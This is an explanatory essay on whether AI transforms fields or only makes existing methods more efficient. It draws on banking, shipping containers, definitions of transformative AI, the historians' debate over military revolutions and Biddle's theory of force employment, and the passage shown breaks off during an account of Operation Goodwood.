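# How to judge whether AI is transforming a field or making existing methods more efficient

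## Doing the same thing faster or doing something different

A new technology can let people do what they already do with less time, money or labour, which is usually called an efficiency gain. It can also change what they do, who can do it and which results are possible, which is usually called transformation. People disagree about which of these artificial intelligence (AI) is bringing to warfare, science and the economy. Retail banking offers an example of each, both involving the same job.

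American banks began installing cash machines in large numbers in the late 1970s. A transaction at a machine cost the bank 27 cents, against $1.07 with a human teller, according to David Oks's essay *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026). Many people expected tellers to disappear. The number of tellers per branch did fall, from about 21 to about 13, but branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and customers kept banking there. Oks quotes the economist David Autor's figures for 1988 to 2004, when the number of tellers per branch fell by over a third and the number of urban branches rose by over 40 percent. Those changes nearly cancel out, though Autor also credits deregulation for the growth in branches. A University of Michigan case study puts teller jobs at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010. Fortune (2026) describes the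 total as broadly stable from 1980 on, so most of that growth must have come before then.

Banking from home removed many customers' reason to visit a branch. A household survey by the FDIC (2024), the US agency that insures deposits, found that the share of American households with a bank account who mainly used a teller to deal with their bank fell from 33.3 percent in 2013 to 15.1 percent in 2023. The share who mainly used a mobile phone rose from 5.5 to 48.3 percent. Some newer banks exist only as apps. Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts all teller jobs, counted 339,200 in 2025 and projects a further 13 percent fall by 2035, partly because banks are closing branches.

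Oks attributes the job losses to the iPhone, but the dates do not quite support that. About 97,000 of the 168,000 lost full-time jobs had gone by 2016, when between 9 and 15 percent of households banked mainly by phone and about 37 percent mainly by computer. Remote banking as a whole, which began on the computer and moved to the phone, fits the dates better.

The cash machine was mostly an efficiency gain, meaning that the same methods produced the same kind of result with less time, money or labour. Remote banking comes much closer to a transformation, which is a change in methods, organisation and attainable results large enough that the old methods no longer compete. Neither definition depends on jobs. Teller numbers are a convenient marker because tellers work in branches, but an efficiency gain can eliminate an occupation if demand for its product does not grow, and a transformation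 can create work. The examples don't fit the definitions perfectly. The cash machine let people withdraw money at midnight, which tellers did not, and remote banking has not fully replaced the older methods, since almost every household with an account still used a teller or cash machine at least once in 2023.

### Why the line is hard to draw at the time

The banking cases are fairly easy to sort in hindsight. Sorting a change that is still under way is much harder, partly because a large enough efficiency gain can turn into a transformation.

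The shipping container is the standard example. In 1954 the SS *Warrior* carried 194,582 bags, barrels, crates and cartons from Brooklyn to Bremerhaven, and dockers handled each one at both ends. Two years later the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 truck bodies from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. Loading cost him 15.8 cents a ton, against $5.83 on an ordinary ship, according to the historian Marc Levinson in *The Box That Shrank the World*. An observer in 1956 could reasonably have called this an efficiency gain, since the goods still went by sea between existing ports. Loading and unloading made up a little over a third of the cost of a typical voyage, so even eliminating that cost would have cut the total by only about that much. The rest of the effect came after shipping lines agreed on a standard box, which took years, and ports, railways and shipowners then rebuilt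 around it.

Container ships first crossed the Atlantic in 1966, and within three years they carried almost all trade on the northern route. Manufacturers broke up giant plants that made everything on one site and bought parts from specialised factories, eventually on other continents. Containers clearly made the old way of loading general cargo uncompetitive. Levinson goes further and writes that there would be no globalisation without the container, which seems too strong given that tariffs and telecommunications changed in the same decades.

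A large enough fall in cost can lead people to do different things, because they take up an activity only when its value to them exceeds its cost. A modest fall makes existing activities cheaper and starts few new ones. If the cost keeps falling, many things that nobody had bothered to do become worth doing, and these can come to outnumber the old uses. For example, container shipping made it worthwhile to send cotton socks across an ocean, when previously only the best garments had been worth shipping.

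Genome sequencing followed the same pattern. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that a good draft of a human genome cost about $14 million in 2006 and under $1,500 by late 2015, a more than 9,000-fold fall. Much of the fall came from new sequencing methods rather than from making the old one cheaper. Researchers moved from producing a single reference sequence to comparing the genomes of individual people, which is a different kind of study. The cash machine cut the cost of a transaction to about a quarter. Three cases are too few to establish a rule linking the size of a cost reduction to a change in the kind of work people do.

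Transformations also tend to look unimpressive at first. The economist Nathan Rosenberg collected examples in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*. Alexander Graham Bell titled his 1876 telephone patent "Improvements in Telegraphy", and the telegraph company Western Union declined to buy it for $100,000. When Bell Labs made the transistor public in December 1947, the *New York Times* reported it in a radio column on its inside pages and suggested a use in hearing aids. In 1940 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, but within a year British engineers were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

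Many of these judges were roughly right about the technology as it then existed. New technologies usually arrive in a primitive state, and the first electronic computer, with 18,000 vacuum tubes in a room over 100 feet long, had a small market. People failed to foresee the improvements that followed and, sometimes, a second invention that the first one needed. Bell's patent lawyers saw no use for the laser in telephony, and it had none until optical fibre was developed.

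An unimpressive start is still not a good sign. Rosenberg deliberately chose his cases from the most important innovations of the twentieth century, and he notes that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. Efficiency gains can also get a cool reception. In 1977, most customers at a Citibank branch in Queens preferred to queue for a teller rather than use the ATM.

### What "transformative AI" means

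"Transformative AI" means much more than AI that transforms a field. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Remote banking, for example, changed retail banking, but that was a far smaller change than either revolution.

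Because that leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people come to regard as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
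- A technology that itself consists of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The wage condition concerns what AI systems can do, while the rough definition concerns their effect on the world. Karnofsky grants that neither the detailed definition nor the rough one strictly implies the other, though he thinks AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too. Much of the later disagreement is about how capability relates to effect. Someone can believe that machines will soon be able to do most paid work and still expect it to take decades for economies to look very different.

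Similar language has also made the term harder to understand. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, in part because it sounds so similar to talk of a "4th industrial revolution". By 2018 the White House was already describing AI as quickly transforming American life.

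*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) distinguishes levels of transformative change. Every level requires practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo, however determined, knowledgeable or well resourced. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would very likely cause a catastrophic number of deaths. Beyond that, changes vary in how many parts of life they affect and in how large they are for their period.

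| Level | What it requires | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life, typically with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
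| Radically transformative AI | Change that is also extreme enough to shift measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

The levels help show when people mean different things by "transformative AI". Karnofsky uses the term for AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which corresponds to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's top level. Their own "transformative AI" is on the scale of electricity. Two people using these different definitions could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived. Without a qualifier, the term is best kept for Karnofsky's sense, because economists already call technologies like electricity general-purpose technologies, meaning that they keep improving, spread through most sectors and prompt further inventions.

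The scheme has three weaknesses. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each level by an AI system's potential for impact, so a lack of impact so far cannot refute a claim that a system belongs there. They also assume, for convenience, that breadth and extremity rise together, which puts nuclear weapons at the lowest level even though their effect on relations between great powers was extreme. Finally, irreversibility by itself is a poor measure of importance. The QWERTY keyboard, from an 1878 typewriter patent, is another of their examples of a lasting choice, but it matters far less.

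### What turns on the answer

A forecaster who thinks AI is making a field more efficient can extrapolate from the field's past progress and raise the forecast a little. If AI is transforming the field, that record is a poor guide. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who called the industrial revolution a "phase transition" after which the old parameters no longer held. They also ask whether smaller changes give warning of a transformation. Steam power began as a single technology and went on to transform civilisation, but nuclear weapons did not lead to broader change, and a radical change might come without a smaller one before it.

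Defence planners have to commit money years before they know whether a new weapon will make their existing methods more efficient or transform how they fight. If it is an efficiency gain, they can buy it and issue it to the units they have. If it is a transformation, they need different units and different training, and they have to give up equipment that still works. An army may reorganise around a weapon that opponents soon learn to counter, and so give up its old structure for nothing. But if it keeps that structure when the weapon is a transformation, it risks falling behind, as the ports of New York, London and San Francisco did when they fought to keep traditional cargo handling because their piers and streets did not suit containers.

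Research funders can use the answer to set priorities, as Karnofsky's essay illustrates. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10 percent or more, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would yield an estimate of at least 1 percent. He wrote that without that belief, his organisation would probably still have focused on risks from AI, but at a lower priority.

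Economic policymakers face different dangers in each case. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a speech by US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, compares an incremental scenario with a transformative one. In the incremental scenario, AI helps people do their present work better and productivity rises steadily. The danger is financial, because investors who paid for a transformation may get only an efficiency gain, much as they did in the dot-com years. In the transformative scenario, AI itself directs research, some workers lose their jobs, economic power may become concentrated in a few firms, and finance may need new institutions. Barr expected elements of both. A year later, according to Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026), he described three scenarios, ranging from adoption that wrecks the job market to adoption that stalls.

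### Why military history, and four positions

Military history is a good place to study the distinction because soldiers, inventors and historians have announced so many revolutions in it, including gunpowder, the tank, the bomber and the precision-guided bomb. Armies keep unusually good records of what they had, what they did with it and what they lost. Historians also know how the wars ended, while nobody yet knows how AI will turn out. One complication is that opponents in war adapt, as competitors in business do to a lesser degree.

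One view is that new weapons, combined with new ideas and organisation, occasionally leave older forces unable to compete, which strategists call a revolution in military affairs. Others answer that how armies use their weapons matters more than the weapons themselves, since armies with similar weapons have had very different results depending on how they fought. Economists argue that broad technologies transform slowly, because firms must rebuild their work around a new technology before they get its full benefit. A fourth view, which challenges the other three, is that AI breaks the pattern because people had to reorganise around earlier machines, while AI may be able to do some of the reorganising itself.

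A person can hold more than one of these views. Oks expects disappointing productivity gains as long as companies fit AI into jobs designed for humans, which is the slow view. He also expects that AI will eventually build for itself the structures needed to make full use of it, which neither electricity nor the steam engine could do.

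## The historians' argument over military revolutions

Historians disagree about whether new weapons and tactics remade European armies and, through them, European states. The argument began in 1955, when Michael Roberts, a specialist on Sweden, claimed in his inaugural lecture at Queen's University Belfast that warfare had gone through a revolution between 1560 and 1660. George Clark took up the idea in lectures he published in 1958. It then entered the textbooks, and almost nobody challenged it for two decades.

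### Roberts: from drill to the state

Roberts traces a causal chain that starts with tactics. In the early sixteenth century, infantry fought in huge squares of pikemen. Maurice of Nassau, who commanded the Dutch army in the 1590s, and later King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden instead arranged their men in lines of smaller units that fired muskets in volleys. Soldiers needed long drilling to do this, and governments had to pay for it.

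Geoffrey Parker (1976), in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, sets out the steps that followed. Dismissing trained soldiers at the end of the campaigning season wasted what rulers had spent on them, so rulers began to keep permanent armies. Generals who trusted their troops not to run away could attempt more, such as directing several armies at once under one plan, which took far more men. Bigger armies cost more, did more damage and needed more officials, which made war a heavier burden on rulers and civilians. Black, in *Was there a Military Revolution in Early Modern Europe?*, summarizes the argument as the claim that the modern art of war made the modern state both possible and necessary.

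The last step made this a military revolution, meaning a change in warfare that also reshapes states and societies. Roberts knew that the same century produced military academies and many books on war. Leonard's *Inevitable Evolutions* (2001), a US Army monograph, points out that Roberts did not count such innovations as revolutionary by themselves.

### Parker: fortresses and money

Parker accepted the end of this chain but doubted the beginning. Roberts had used Spanish infantry as his example of backwardness, but by the 1560s it already fought in companies of 120 to 150 men, and its recruits trained in garrisons for a year or two before they saw the front. In 1634 Spanish infantry routed the reformed Swedish army at Nördlingen. Armies had also started growing too early for Roberts's explanation. Emperor Charles V had 55,000 men at the siege of Metz in 1552, before Maurice was born, and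 Spain's army in the Low Countries numbered 86,000 in 1574, when Maurice was six.

Parker's alternative cause was a new kind of fortress. By the mid-fifteenth century cannon could bring down the high, thin walls of medieval towns and castles. Italian architects responded with low, thick walls and projecting bastions, a design they had perfected by the 1520s. Cannon could not breach these walls, so attackers had to surround the town and starve it, which took many men. At the siege of 's-Hertogenbosch in 1629, according to University of Oregon lecture notes, the besiegers needed a ring of earthworks 40 kilometres long and an army of 25,000. Parker called the design the *trace italienne* but has since withdrawn the name, reporting in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?* (2022) that he can find no use of it before his own 1972 book.

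Fortresses explain why commanders wanted more men, but governments still had to find them. Knights were scarce because few people could afford the horses and armour. A pikeman's equipment cost little more than his wages for a week, so once pikemen had shown they could stop cavalry, army size had no obvious limit. Even so, more than fifty years passed between the Swiss pikemen's final victory over Burgundy in 1477 and the first major increase in army size in the 1530s. Growth then stopped until the 1580s, because no government could organise, pay and supply a larger force.

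The Dutch solved the problem of paying their soldiers by being reliable borrowers. They always paid interest and repaid capital on time, and in an emergency they could raise a million florins at 3 percent in two days. Between 1621 and 1648 their army fought Spain without a mutiny, while Spain's unpaid soldiers mutinied regularly. England copied Dutch finance after 1689.

By Parker's figures, the French army grew from 40,000 soldiers in the 1470s to 150,000 in the 1630s and 400,000 in the 1700s. He concluded that the growth in scale alone justified Roberts's term, "military revolution". His 1988 book extended the thesis to the rest of the world. The states of western Europe claimed less than a tenth of the world's habitable land in 1500 and just over a third by 1775. Parker credited much of that expansion to heavy artillery, the new fortresses, sailing warships and massed infantry fire, and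 to the ability to combine them into a system.

### Rogers: several short revolutions

The subtitle of Parker's book gave the dates 1500 to 1800, and many readers objected that revolutions do not last three centuries. Clifford Rogers offered a way out. A revolution, according to Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War*, is a single reversal of a state of affairs, and it takes no longer than one long human life. He found at least four of them on land between 1300 and 1800:

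- In the fourteenth century, common foot soldiers with pikes and longbows ended the dominance of aristocratic cavalry.
- From the 1420s to the 1440s, cannon ended the defender's long-standing advantage in sieges.
- In the sixteenth century, the new fortresses gave that advantage back.
- Roberts's own revolution of drill, bureaucracy and larger armies came last.

Rogers thinks the infantry revolution changed politics as well as battles. In the mid-thirteenth century a knight's horses, armour and weapons cost about £32, more than ten years' wages for a foot archer. A crossbowman's kit could cost about a fortieth as much, so armies could now draw on the whole population. In England the Commons first met separately from the Lords in 1341, soon after a run of victories won by archers. Rogers grants that the government's need for the commoners' money mattered too. Battles also became deadlier,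 because knights had taken each other prisoner for ransom and a captured peasant brought little.

The artillery revolution is the more useful case because it began as an efficiency gain. European illustrators were drawing cannon by 1326. In 1353 a small gun cost a fifth as much as a springald, an older siege engine, but was no more powerful than the machines used alongside it. For about a century, besiegers mostly used guns to wreck houses inside a town while they waited for the inhabitants to starve. Rouen held out for almost six months in 1418 and 1419 despite a heavy bombardment.

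Then, between about 1400 and 1430, several improvements arrived together. Gunsmiths learned to build long barrels from iron staves and hoops, which made shots faster and more accurate. Ironworkers added limestone to their furnaces and got more iron from the same ore, which helped cut the price of a gun by about a third. Powder makers began to form gunpowder into grains, which burned much faster than loose powder. Harfleur held out against an English siege for more than three months in 1440 but surrendered to the French after seventeen days of bombardment in 1449.

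Rogers called this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term from biology. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge had proposed in 1972 that species evolve in short bursts of rapid change between long periods of near stability. Rogers also allowed for slow improvement between the bursts. In his account, the process continued because each military revolution was an attempt to correct an imbalance that the previous one had created.

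The model keeps the word "revolution" but multiplies the number of revolutions. In a review of *The Military Revolution Debate*, a 1995 collection that Rogers edited, Cushing complains that Rogers's artillery revolution happens twice, that his administrative revolution never ends, and that several contributors devise a revolution to suit their own period. Parker was more impressed, and in 2022 he announced that he would rebuild his own thesis around punctuated equilibrium.

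### Did the armies make the states?

Roberts and Parker both connect the growth of armies to the growth of governments, and several historians have disputed that connection. John Lynn discounted the French army's official figures, which listed many soldiers who did not exist, and still found a dramatic increase in its size. But when he tested whether fortresses had driven this growth, he concluded, in Cushing's summary, that economics, politics and strategy mattered more. Simon Adams, in the same collection, argues that the Reformation turned armies into occupying forces, which needed many more garrisons.

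Parrott (1985), in *Strategy and Tactics in the Thirty Years' War*, separates the number of men a ruler paid from the number he brought to a battle. The armies that met in battle in the 1640s and 1650s were no larger than those of the previous century, and in his account they grew only under Louis XIV. Total numbers rose earlier, because rulers used troops to hold down territory and their rivals had to keep up. These rulers lacked the revenue and officials to run such forces, so they hired private contractors, who raised regiments on credit and recovered some of the money by extorting cash from the regions where the troops were stationed. This contradicts the idea that larger armies rested on more capable governments in the 1620s and 1630s, central decades of the century Roberts described. Parrott accepts that governments in France, Sweden and Prussia had that capacity later in the seventeenth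 century, so Roberts may have been right about the connection but dated it too early.

Spain is a difficult case for every side of the argument. I. A. A. Thompson accepts that there was a military revolution but argues that Spain, the greatest power of the age, failed to go through it. He attributes most of the extra cost of its armies to small units, which required more salaried officers.

Parker eventually concluded that war and society, like the two strands of a DNA molecule, were too closely entwined for anyone to say which caused changes in the other. That is probably sensible, but it gives up much of what made Roberts's thesis striking, which was its claim that military change came first.

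### Did the new tactics win battles?

Parrott also doubts that the reforms won battles. In his account, infantry in a prepared position had become almost impossible to break from the front. Armies won when their cavalry beat the enemy's cavalry on the wings and then attacked the infantry from the side or rear. He also holds that experienced, confident troops mattered more than formations.

Parrott and Parker disagree about Lützen, the 1632 battle in which Gustavus Adolphus died. Parrott emphasises the collapse of the opposing cavalry on one flank, which almost gave the Swedes an outright victory. Parker calls it the first battle in history decided by volleys of musket fire. His evidence includes nearly 3,000 bullets from the battlefield, most of them of one calibre, and 47 skeletons from a mass grave, in which bullets had killed more men than blades had. The skeletons are a small sample,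 since Parker notes that more than 6,000 soldiers died there. They also show how men died rather than what made an army give way, which is what Parrott disputes. Parker himself rated the technique lower in 1976, when he thought that firing by successive ranks had limited practical value until soldiers had better muskets.

Jeremy Black has been the most persistent critic. He places the major changes either in the Middle Ages or after 1660, and sees Roberts's century as a relatively quiet interval between them. He also criticizes the thesis as technological determinism because it assumes that new weapons bring about new tactics, armies and states more or less on their own. Andrew Ayton and J. L. Price's *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* reports that historians widely accept the basic concept but disagree considerably about its content and timing.

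Parker's 1976 article is hard to accuse of determinism, because in it cheap pikes and new fortresses achieve little until governments can raise the money. The charge is stronger against the claim about European expansion, because other societies had the same weapons and in some cases the same techniques. An Ottoman chronicler described musketeers firing by ranks in 1595, a year after Maurice's cousin proposed the method in a letter, and a Chinese manual of the 1630s illustrates it. Williamson Murray, in *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West*, judges that during their sixteenth-century civil wars the Japanese adapted to gunpowder as fast as Europeans did. Parker replies that only the Dutch version of firing by ranks led to battles like Lützen. That is a fair point about the origins of European tactics, but to explain overseas conquest he has to rely on the whole combination, including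 ships and fortresses.

Results varied within Europe too. Parrott, in *The Utility of Fortifications in Early Modern Europe*, finds that the new fortresses protected a state only if it also had a field army able to relieve them. Some Italian princes paid for fortresses but did not maintain such an army.

### How the idea reached the Pentagon

The phrase "military revolution" began in a forecast that proved wrong. In 1761 the British officer Campbell Dalrymple wrote that people were losing their fear of musket fire, and that this might in time lead armies to return to the weapons they had used before gunpowder. Two centuries later, people again used the idea to make forecasts.

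Soviet theorists in the 1980s wrote of a "Military-Technical Revolution". They believed that the United States, by linking surveillance to precision weapons, was undermining Soviet plans to fight a war in Europe with larger numbers and successive waves of troops. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Marshall adapted the idea as director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Marshall and his colleagues compared the new weapons with past cases such as blitzkrieg and nuclear weapons. He concluded that technology makes a revolution possible, but that one happens only when armed forces develop new concepts of operation and, in many cases, new organisations.

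Andrew Krepinevich, who had worked for Marshall, gave the idea its best-known form in a 1994 article, The National Interest's *Cavalry to Computer*. His definition has four elements:

- *Technological change* provides new possibilities, such as the petrol engine and the radio.
- *Systems development* turns them into equipment, such as a tank with a radio in it.
- *Operational innovation* is a new idea of how to fight with that equipment.
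- *Organisational adaptation* creates the units that can carry out the idea.

Every element is necessary, and together they must produce a dramatic increase in military effectiveness, often tenfold or more. Krepinevich does not require the change to be quick. The shift from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships took about half a century, and the shift to nuclear missiles took about fifteen years. For him, the revolutionary part is the fairly short period in which people recognise that the old ways of measuring military strength no longer work.

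He found as many as ten cases since the fourteenth century. He called them military revolutions, but his definition covers only changes within the armed forces, so they are revolutions in military affairs (RMAs) in the narrower sense.

| Krepinevich's revolution | Approximate period | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | 14th century | Archers and pikemen displaced heavy cavalry |
| Artillery | From the 1420s | Cannon ended the defender's advantage in sieges |
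| Sail and shot | 1490s to 1650 | Sailing ships with heavy guns replaced galleys |
| Fortress | 16th century | Low walls with bastions restored the defender's advantage |
| Gunpowder | 1550s to 1630s | Lines of musketeers replaced squares of pikemen |
| Napoleonic | From the 1790s | Mass conscription, lighter guns and self-sufficient divisions |
| Land warfare | 19th century | Railways, the telegraph and rifled weapons |
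| Naval | 1840s to 1906 | Steam, metal hulls and long-range guns |
| Interwar | 1918 to 1939 | Tanks, aircraft, radio and radar in new kinds of unit |
| Nuclear | From 1945 | Nuclear warheads and, later, ballistic missiles |

Krepinevich's list draws heavily on Rogers and Parker. Like Rosenberg's collection of underrated inventions, it includes only successes, so a planner cannot use it to estimate how often a promising technology comes to nothing. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has compiled a list of such false alarms.

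Krepinevich applied his own standard strictly to the Gulf War of 1991, which had made the subject fashionable. He thought the war was an early sign of a revolution still to come, though many people took the quick American victory as proof that one had already occurred. American forces had shown no dramatic change in doctrine and no major new kinds of unit. They had dropped about nine thousand laser-guided bombs, roughly as many as they had dropped on Southeast Asia in the Linebacker campaign of 1972.

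Krepinevich also warned that a lead does not last. He found no case in the previous two centuries in which one country kept a revolution to itself for long. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the first battleship armed entirely with big guns, in 1906, and by 1910 Germany had partly offset the advantage with battleships of its own.

### Two kinds of revolution, or none

MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray, in a book of 2001, separated what Krepinevich had run together. John F. Morris, writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, summarises their scheme. A military revolution changes the framework of war and recasts states and societies along with armies. An RMA is a cluster of technological, tactical, doctrinal or organisational changes within the military sphere. Knox and Murray count only five military revolutions in the West since the early seventeenth century:

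- the creation of the modern state and its military institutions
- the French Revolution
- the Industrial Revolution
- the First World War, which combined the previous three
- nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles

Each of the five military revolutions brought a number of RMAs with it. Two of the five began outside the armed forces, the reverse of Roberts's order, in which tactics changed and society followed. Distinguishing military revolutions from RMAs also settles some apparent disagreements. If one person says that a new weapon has transformed war, meaning only that armies now fight differently, and another denies that anything has happened on the scale of the French Revolution, both can be right.

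The strategist Colin Gray went further in his scepticism. He held that an RMA is an interpretation that analysts impose on events, not an object they can discover. The varying counts support him, since they draw largely on the same battles. Roberts counts one revolution, Rogers four on land by 1800, Krepinevich ten, and Knox and Murray five. Some counts can still be better than others, because an interpretation can fit the evidence badly. Parrott's figures on the size of field armies, for example, would be a problem for Roberts's argument under any definition of a revolution.

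Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, reviews the more practical objections that Gray published in 1996. Gray complained that enthusiasts concentrated on technology and neglected politics and society. He expected opponents to adapt to whatever worked, so a successful method might soon fail. He also expected the technology to spread quickly, because much of it came from commercial firms. Wirtz finds most of this prescient, though he adds that it mostly restated familiar lessons of military history. In a podcast, *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?*, Horowitz, Pettyjohn and colleagues (2026) were still asking what makes such a change revolutionary and whether one is happening now.

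### The same tanks in 1940

Krepinevich's clearest evidence that organisation matters is Germany's defeat of France in May and June 1940. British and French armoured forces on the Western Front were roughly equal to Germany's in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios, yet Germany won in six weeks. Because the two sides had similar technology and equipment, Krepinevich looked to the other two elements, operational ideas and organisation, to explain the result.

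The German army had concentrated its tanks in panzer divisions, with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers that could keep up with them. These divisions were supposed to break through at one point and keep going, and commanders near the front used radio to redirect them as the situation changed. France also had armoured divisions, but it spread many of its tanks among units that supported infantry advancing on foot. Many French tanks had no radio, so the two armies were less equal in this respect than Krepinevich's comparison suggests. French commanders had prepared for a slower battle. When German tanks crossed the Meuse near Sedan and drove for the Channel, the French repeatedly gave orders that were already out of date.

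Being first with the tank had not helped Britain much. At Cambrai in November 1917 the British attacked with nearly five hundred tanks, supported by aircraft, and broke the German lines on a twelve-kilometre front within hours, but they had no plans to exploit such a fast breakthrough. Britain still led in mechanised warfare early in the interwar period, then lost its lead. Even in Germany, much of the army doubted the new concept until it worked.

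Krepinevich attributes Germany's victory in 1940 primarily to its ideas and organisational flexibility, but one campaign cannot prove this. The French high command had sent its best mobile forces into Belgium and the Netherlands and had little left behind the front at Sedan. France might have held out for longer with the same tanks and doctrine if it had placed its reserve better. The comparison is also between armies with roughly equal technology, so it can show that the way they used tanks mattered, but not that the tanks themselves were unimportant. A German army without tanks could not have carried out the same plan. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States caught up with Germany within a few years.

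### What the historians still dispute

Almost all of these writers would accept that European warfare changed greatly between 1400 and 1700, and that the major states had far larger forces by the end. They also broadly agree that a weapon has its full effect only after people have worked out how to use it and pay for it. They disagree about what counts as a break with the past, what period to examine, and which cause came first.

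Knox and Murray proposed testing for a break in warfare by asking whether a commander from an earlier period could understand later fighting. A battalion commander from 1914, moved to the Western Front in the summer of 1918, would have had great difficulty understanding the fighting there. A British or German commander from 1918 could have understood the concepts that governed fighting in 1940, or even in 1991. Parker applies the same test to earlier wars and finds that the generals of Lützen could have followed the land battles of 1914 with little difficulty.

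The test measures whether ideas have changed, so it gives odd results when the question is who wins. By this standard, the panzer divisions of 1940 were no great break with 1918, although they helped defeat a major power in six weeks. There was also no break on land between 1632 and 1914, although Krepinevich places revolutions associated with Napoleon and the rifle in that period. He looks for large gains in effectiveness, so he finds revolutions that Knox and Murray's commander would not notice.

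The choice of period matters almost as much. Cannon look like a slow evolution if the period starts in 1326 and like a revolution if it starts in 1420. Rogers's limit of one lifetime is reasonable, but he has to decide when each lifetime begins, and he can do so only because he knows, as a gunner in 1400 did not, when cannon began bringing down walls.

The order of causes is the hardest question to settle. Roberts starts with drill, Parker with fortresses and credit, and Rogers with whatever imbalance the last revolution left behind. Parrott and Lynn give more weight to politics. For early warning of the next change, an observer who followed Roberts would watch how soldiers train, while one who followed Parker's account of the Dutch would watch the government's credit.

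## Why the way an army fights can matter more than its weapons

France and Germany had similar tanks in 1940 but got very different results from them. Biddle builds a general theory around cases like this in *Military Power* (2004). He argues that force employment, meaning the tactics and operational methods by which an army uses its people and weapons, explains twentieth-century land warfare better than technology or numbers do.

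### How armies survive modern firepower

By 1914, machine guns and artillery had made it suicidal to move large bodies of troops across open ground. Later weapons can kill from further away, but they still work best against people and vehicles that the shooter can see and reach. An army that wants to take or hold ground therefore has to limit how much of its force it exposes, and for how long. By 1918, the armies of the First World War had developed a set of methods for doing this, which Biddle calls the modern system.

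In the modern system, soldiers use cover, which stops bullets, and concealment, which hides them from the enemy. They spread out and move in small groups whose leaders make their own decisions. Some fire at the defenders to keep their heads down while others advance. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together (combined arms), so each deals with the threats the others handle badly. On a larger scale, a defending commander prepares positions in depth, one behind another, and holds back a reserve to send wherever the enemy breaks in. An attacking commander masses troops on a narrow front and accepts thin lines elsewhere.

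A dug-in tank is one example. Western crews dig a ramp, deep at one end and shallow at the other. The whole tank sits below ground at the deep end, and only the commander can look out. When a target comes into view, the driver moves up to the shallow end, where only the turret shows, and the gunner fires. No tank gun of the 1990s could shoot through that much earth, and a thermal sight, which detects heat, cannot find a tank below ground. A better gun or sight therefore helps the attacker little until the tank comes up to shoot.

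Few armies manage all of this at once. Scattered units need many competent junior leaders and a government that trusts them. Owens (2006) points out in *Transformation*, a review of Biddle's book, that an autocratic state may not want to give junior officers so much freedom. Defence in depth is also politically difficult because it usually means letting the enemy take some ground at first.

New weapons therefore do far more damage to armies that have not mastered the modern system than to armies that have. Biddle expects the gap between the two kinds of army to widen as weapons improve. He expects battles between two skilled armies to change much less and to stay about as slow as those of 1918, with similarly heavy losses.

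### An invented example

Suppose a skilled attacker fights a series of battles with either older or newer weapons, against defenders who either use the modern system or do not. The table shows the share of the defending force that the attacker destroys. All four numbers are invented.

| Attacker's weapons | Defender uses the modern system | Defender does not |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 25% |
| Newer | 13% | 80% |

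The newer weapons add 3 percentage points to the skilled defender's losses and 55 to the unskilled defender's. If one analyst watched only battles against skilled defenders and another watched only battles against unskilled ones, they would probably disagree about whether the weapons were revolutionary, even though both had measured correctly.

There is also no single answer to how much of the 80 percent comes from technology, because weapons and skill interact, and the credit each gets depends on which one the analyst changes first. The top left cell is 10 percent. If the analyst adds the newer weapons first, they account for 3 points and the defender's lack of skill accounts for the other 67. If the analyst takes away the defender's skill first, that accounts for 15 points and the weapons account for 55. Much of the argument about whether technology or skill won a particular war has this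 problem.

### Two battles that went against the weapons

Biddle tested the theory on three historical cases, which he chose because they seemed to favour the rival explanations. The first is Operation Michael, the German attack on the British on the Somme in March 1918. The Germans broke through and advanced 40 miles, although machine guns and artillery had stopped almost every large attack on the Western Front since 1914 and the Germans had hardly any tanks. An observer who looked only at weapons would have expected the attack to fail. But German infantry used the new methods, and the British Third and Fifth Armies made serious mistakes in defence. The Germans suffered an estimated 250,000 casualties and did not destroy the Allied position.

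In July 1944, the British launched Operation Goodwood, attacking near Caen with three armoured divisions after a huge air bombardment. The entire German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks at the time, but it had prepared a deep defence with reserves behind it, and the attack failed to break out. The historian Alexander McKee called it a death ride of the armoured divisions. In the popular account, tanks and aircraft had already ended trench warfare by then.

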